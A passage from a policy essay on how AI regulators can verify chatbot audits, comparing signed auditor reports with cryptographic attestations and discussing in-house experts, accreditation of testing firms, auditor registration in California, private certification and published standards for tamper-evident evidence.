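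A failed check of an attestation or proof doesn't show that the chatbot is abusive, because the provider may have installed an update or used the wrong file. The regulator should ask for another run within a fixed period and treat repeated failures as a breach of the duty to provide evidence. Otherwise a provider with an abusive chatbot could keep blaming the software.

A signed report, unlike an attestation, can include something the auditor wasn't looking for. It also identifies a person whom the regulator can question and, if necessary, punish. If an attestation is false because of an unknown flaw in a chip, the error may be nobody's fault.

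A regulator that can get only one of the three should ask for the report when a chatbot is new, because nobody yet knows how it tends to fail. For later updates, the attestation is more useful because the provider can produce one every time, whereas a new report might take weeks. Requiring a signed report with the attestation attached would be better still, because the auditor could explain what the numbers mean and the regulator could check that they came from the test.

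### In-house experts, accredited testers and published standards

Many regulators would need help to ask these questions today. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) studies the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision. It reports that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. They know the law but need practical methods for judging whether a system is robust or transparent enough to comply with it.

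Hiring experts is the most direct solution. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that American government agencies that use AI themselves develop the ability to evaluate their own systems. It warns that in-house auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people they review. Outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office could check their work, but would also need more technical staff. The paper also proposes a central review office that would focus on the most important systems.

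The same arrangement would suit regulators of AI companies. A small agency needs someone who can ask the eight questions, test a tool with planted faults and recognize an evasive answer. It doesn't need its own cryptographer, because it could send the hardest technical work to a central team. If a dozen agencies shared that team, a vendor rejected by one would also be less likely to find a less careful customer in another.

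Accreditation would let regulators rely on testers whom someone else has already assessed. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a program announced in May that assesses testing companies on technical competence, good standing and finances. The foundation behind it said businesses struggled to identify capable testers because "qualified" had no clear definition. A co-founder of one interested company said many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system.

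Officials will learn less about auditors' competence from California's system. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors who register must list their services, certifications and operating procedures. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years, and they may not audit their own earlier work. These are good rules, but a listed certification is weaker evidence of competence than a passed examination. Officials will learn more from the voluntary tier of state-designated auditors if the state tests applicants' methods as well as reading descriptions of them. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with an oversight body that could fine auditors or revoke their credentials.

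An accredited auditor can still use a bad tool, as the British review of accounting firms suggests. People who test prompts may know little about chip security. Verma and colleagues' list of what an AI auditor needs to know includes statistics, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance and law. Adding cryptography and hardware security would leave very few qualified people. Regulators should therefore accredit tools separately from auditors and require retesting after any major change to the code.

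Meanwhile, private certification is growing. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that in October 2026 the British Standards Institution introduced a service that tests finished language-model applications, including for toxicity. Such a service could supply much of the evidence for the 3% rule, but the regulator would still have to confirm that it used the legal definition of "toxic" and tested the version on sale.

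A published standard for verifiable audits could settle some questions once for everybody, such as which parts of a system the hash must cover, how soon a provider must repeat the test after an update, and who may verify an attestation. Existing rules often lack this level of detail. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. An investigator could therefore receive a complete log and be unable to tell whether someone had edited it.

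One practitioner interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues suggested a three-part format. The law would state, in non-technical language, the minimum that companies must meet. Guidance would describe precise and feasible ways to comply, and best practices would be optional. For the 3% rule, the law would set the limit, and the guidance would name acceptable tools and the number of prompts. Regulators could then withdraw a broken tool from the guidance in a day, without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

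If regulators can begin with only one of experts, standards or accreditation, they should hire a few experts. Without them, an agency can't tell whether a standard is strict enough or an accreditation program is any good, and the companies it regulates will have a strong incentive to design both. Standards should come next, because testers need something to test against. Accreditation will become more important as audits become too numerous for the experts to check themselves.

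Smaller countries could share this work. Ansari argues that an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and that countries that recognize a common authority could rely on each other's results. A regulator in a country with no AI companies may have little chance of inspecting a foreign provider's servers, but it could help pay for the laboratory that tries to break the provider's tools.
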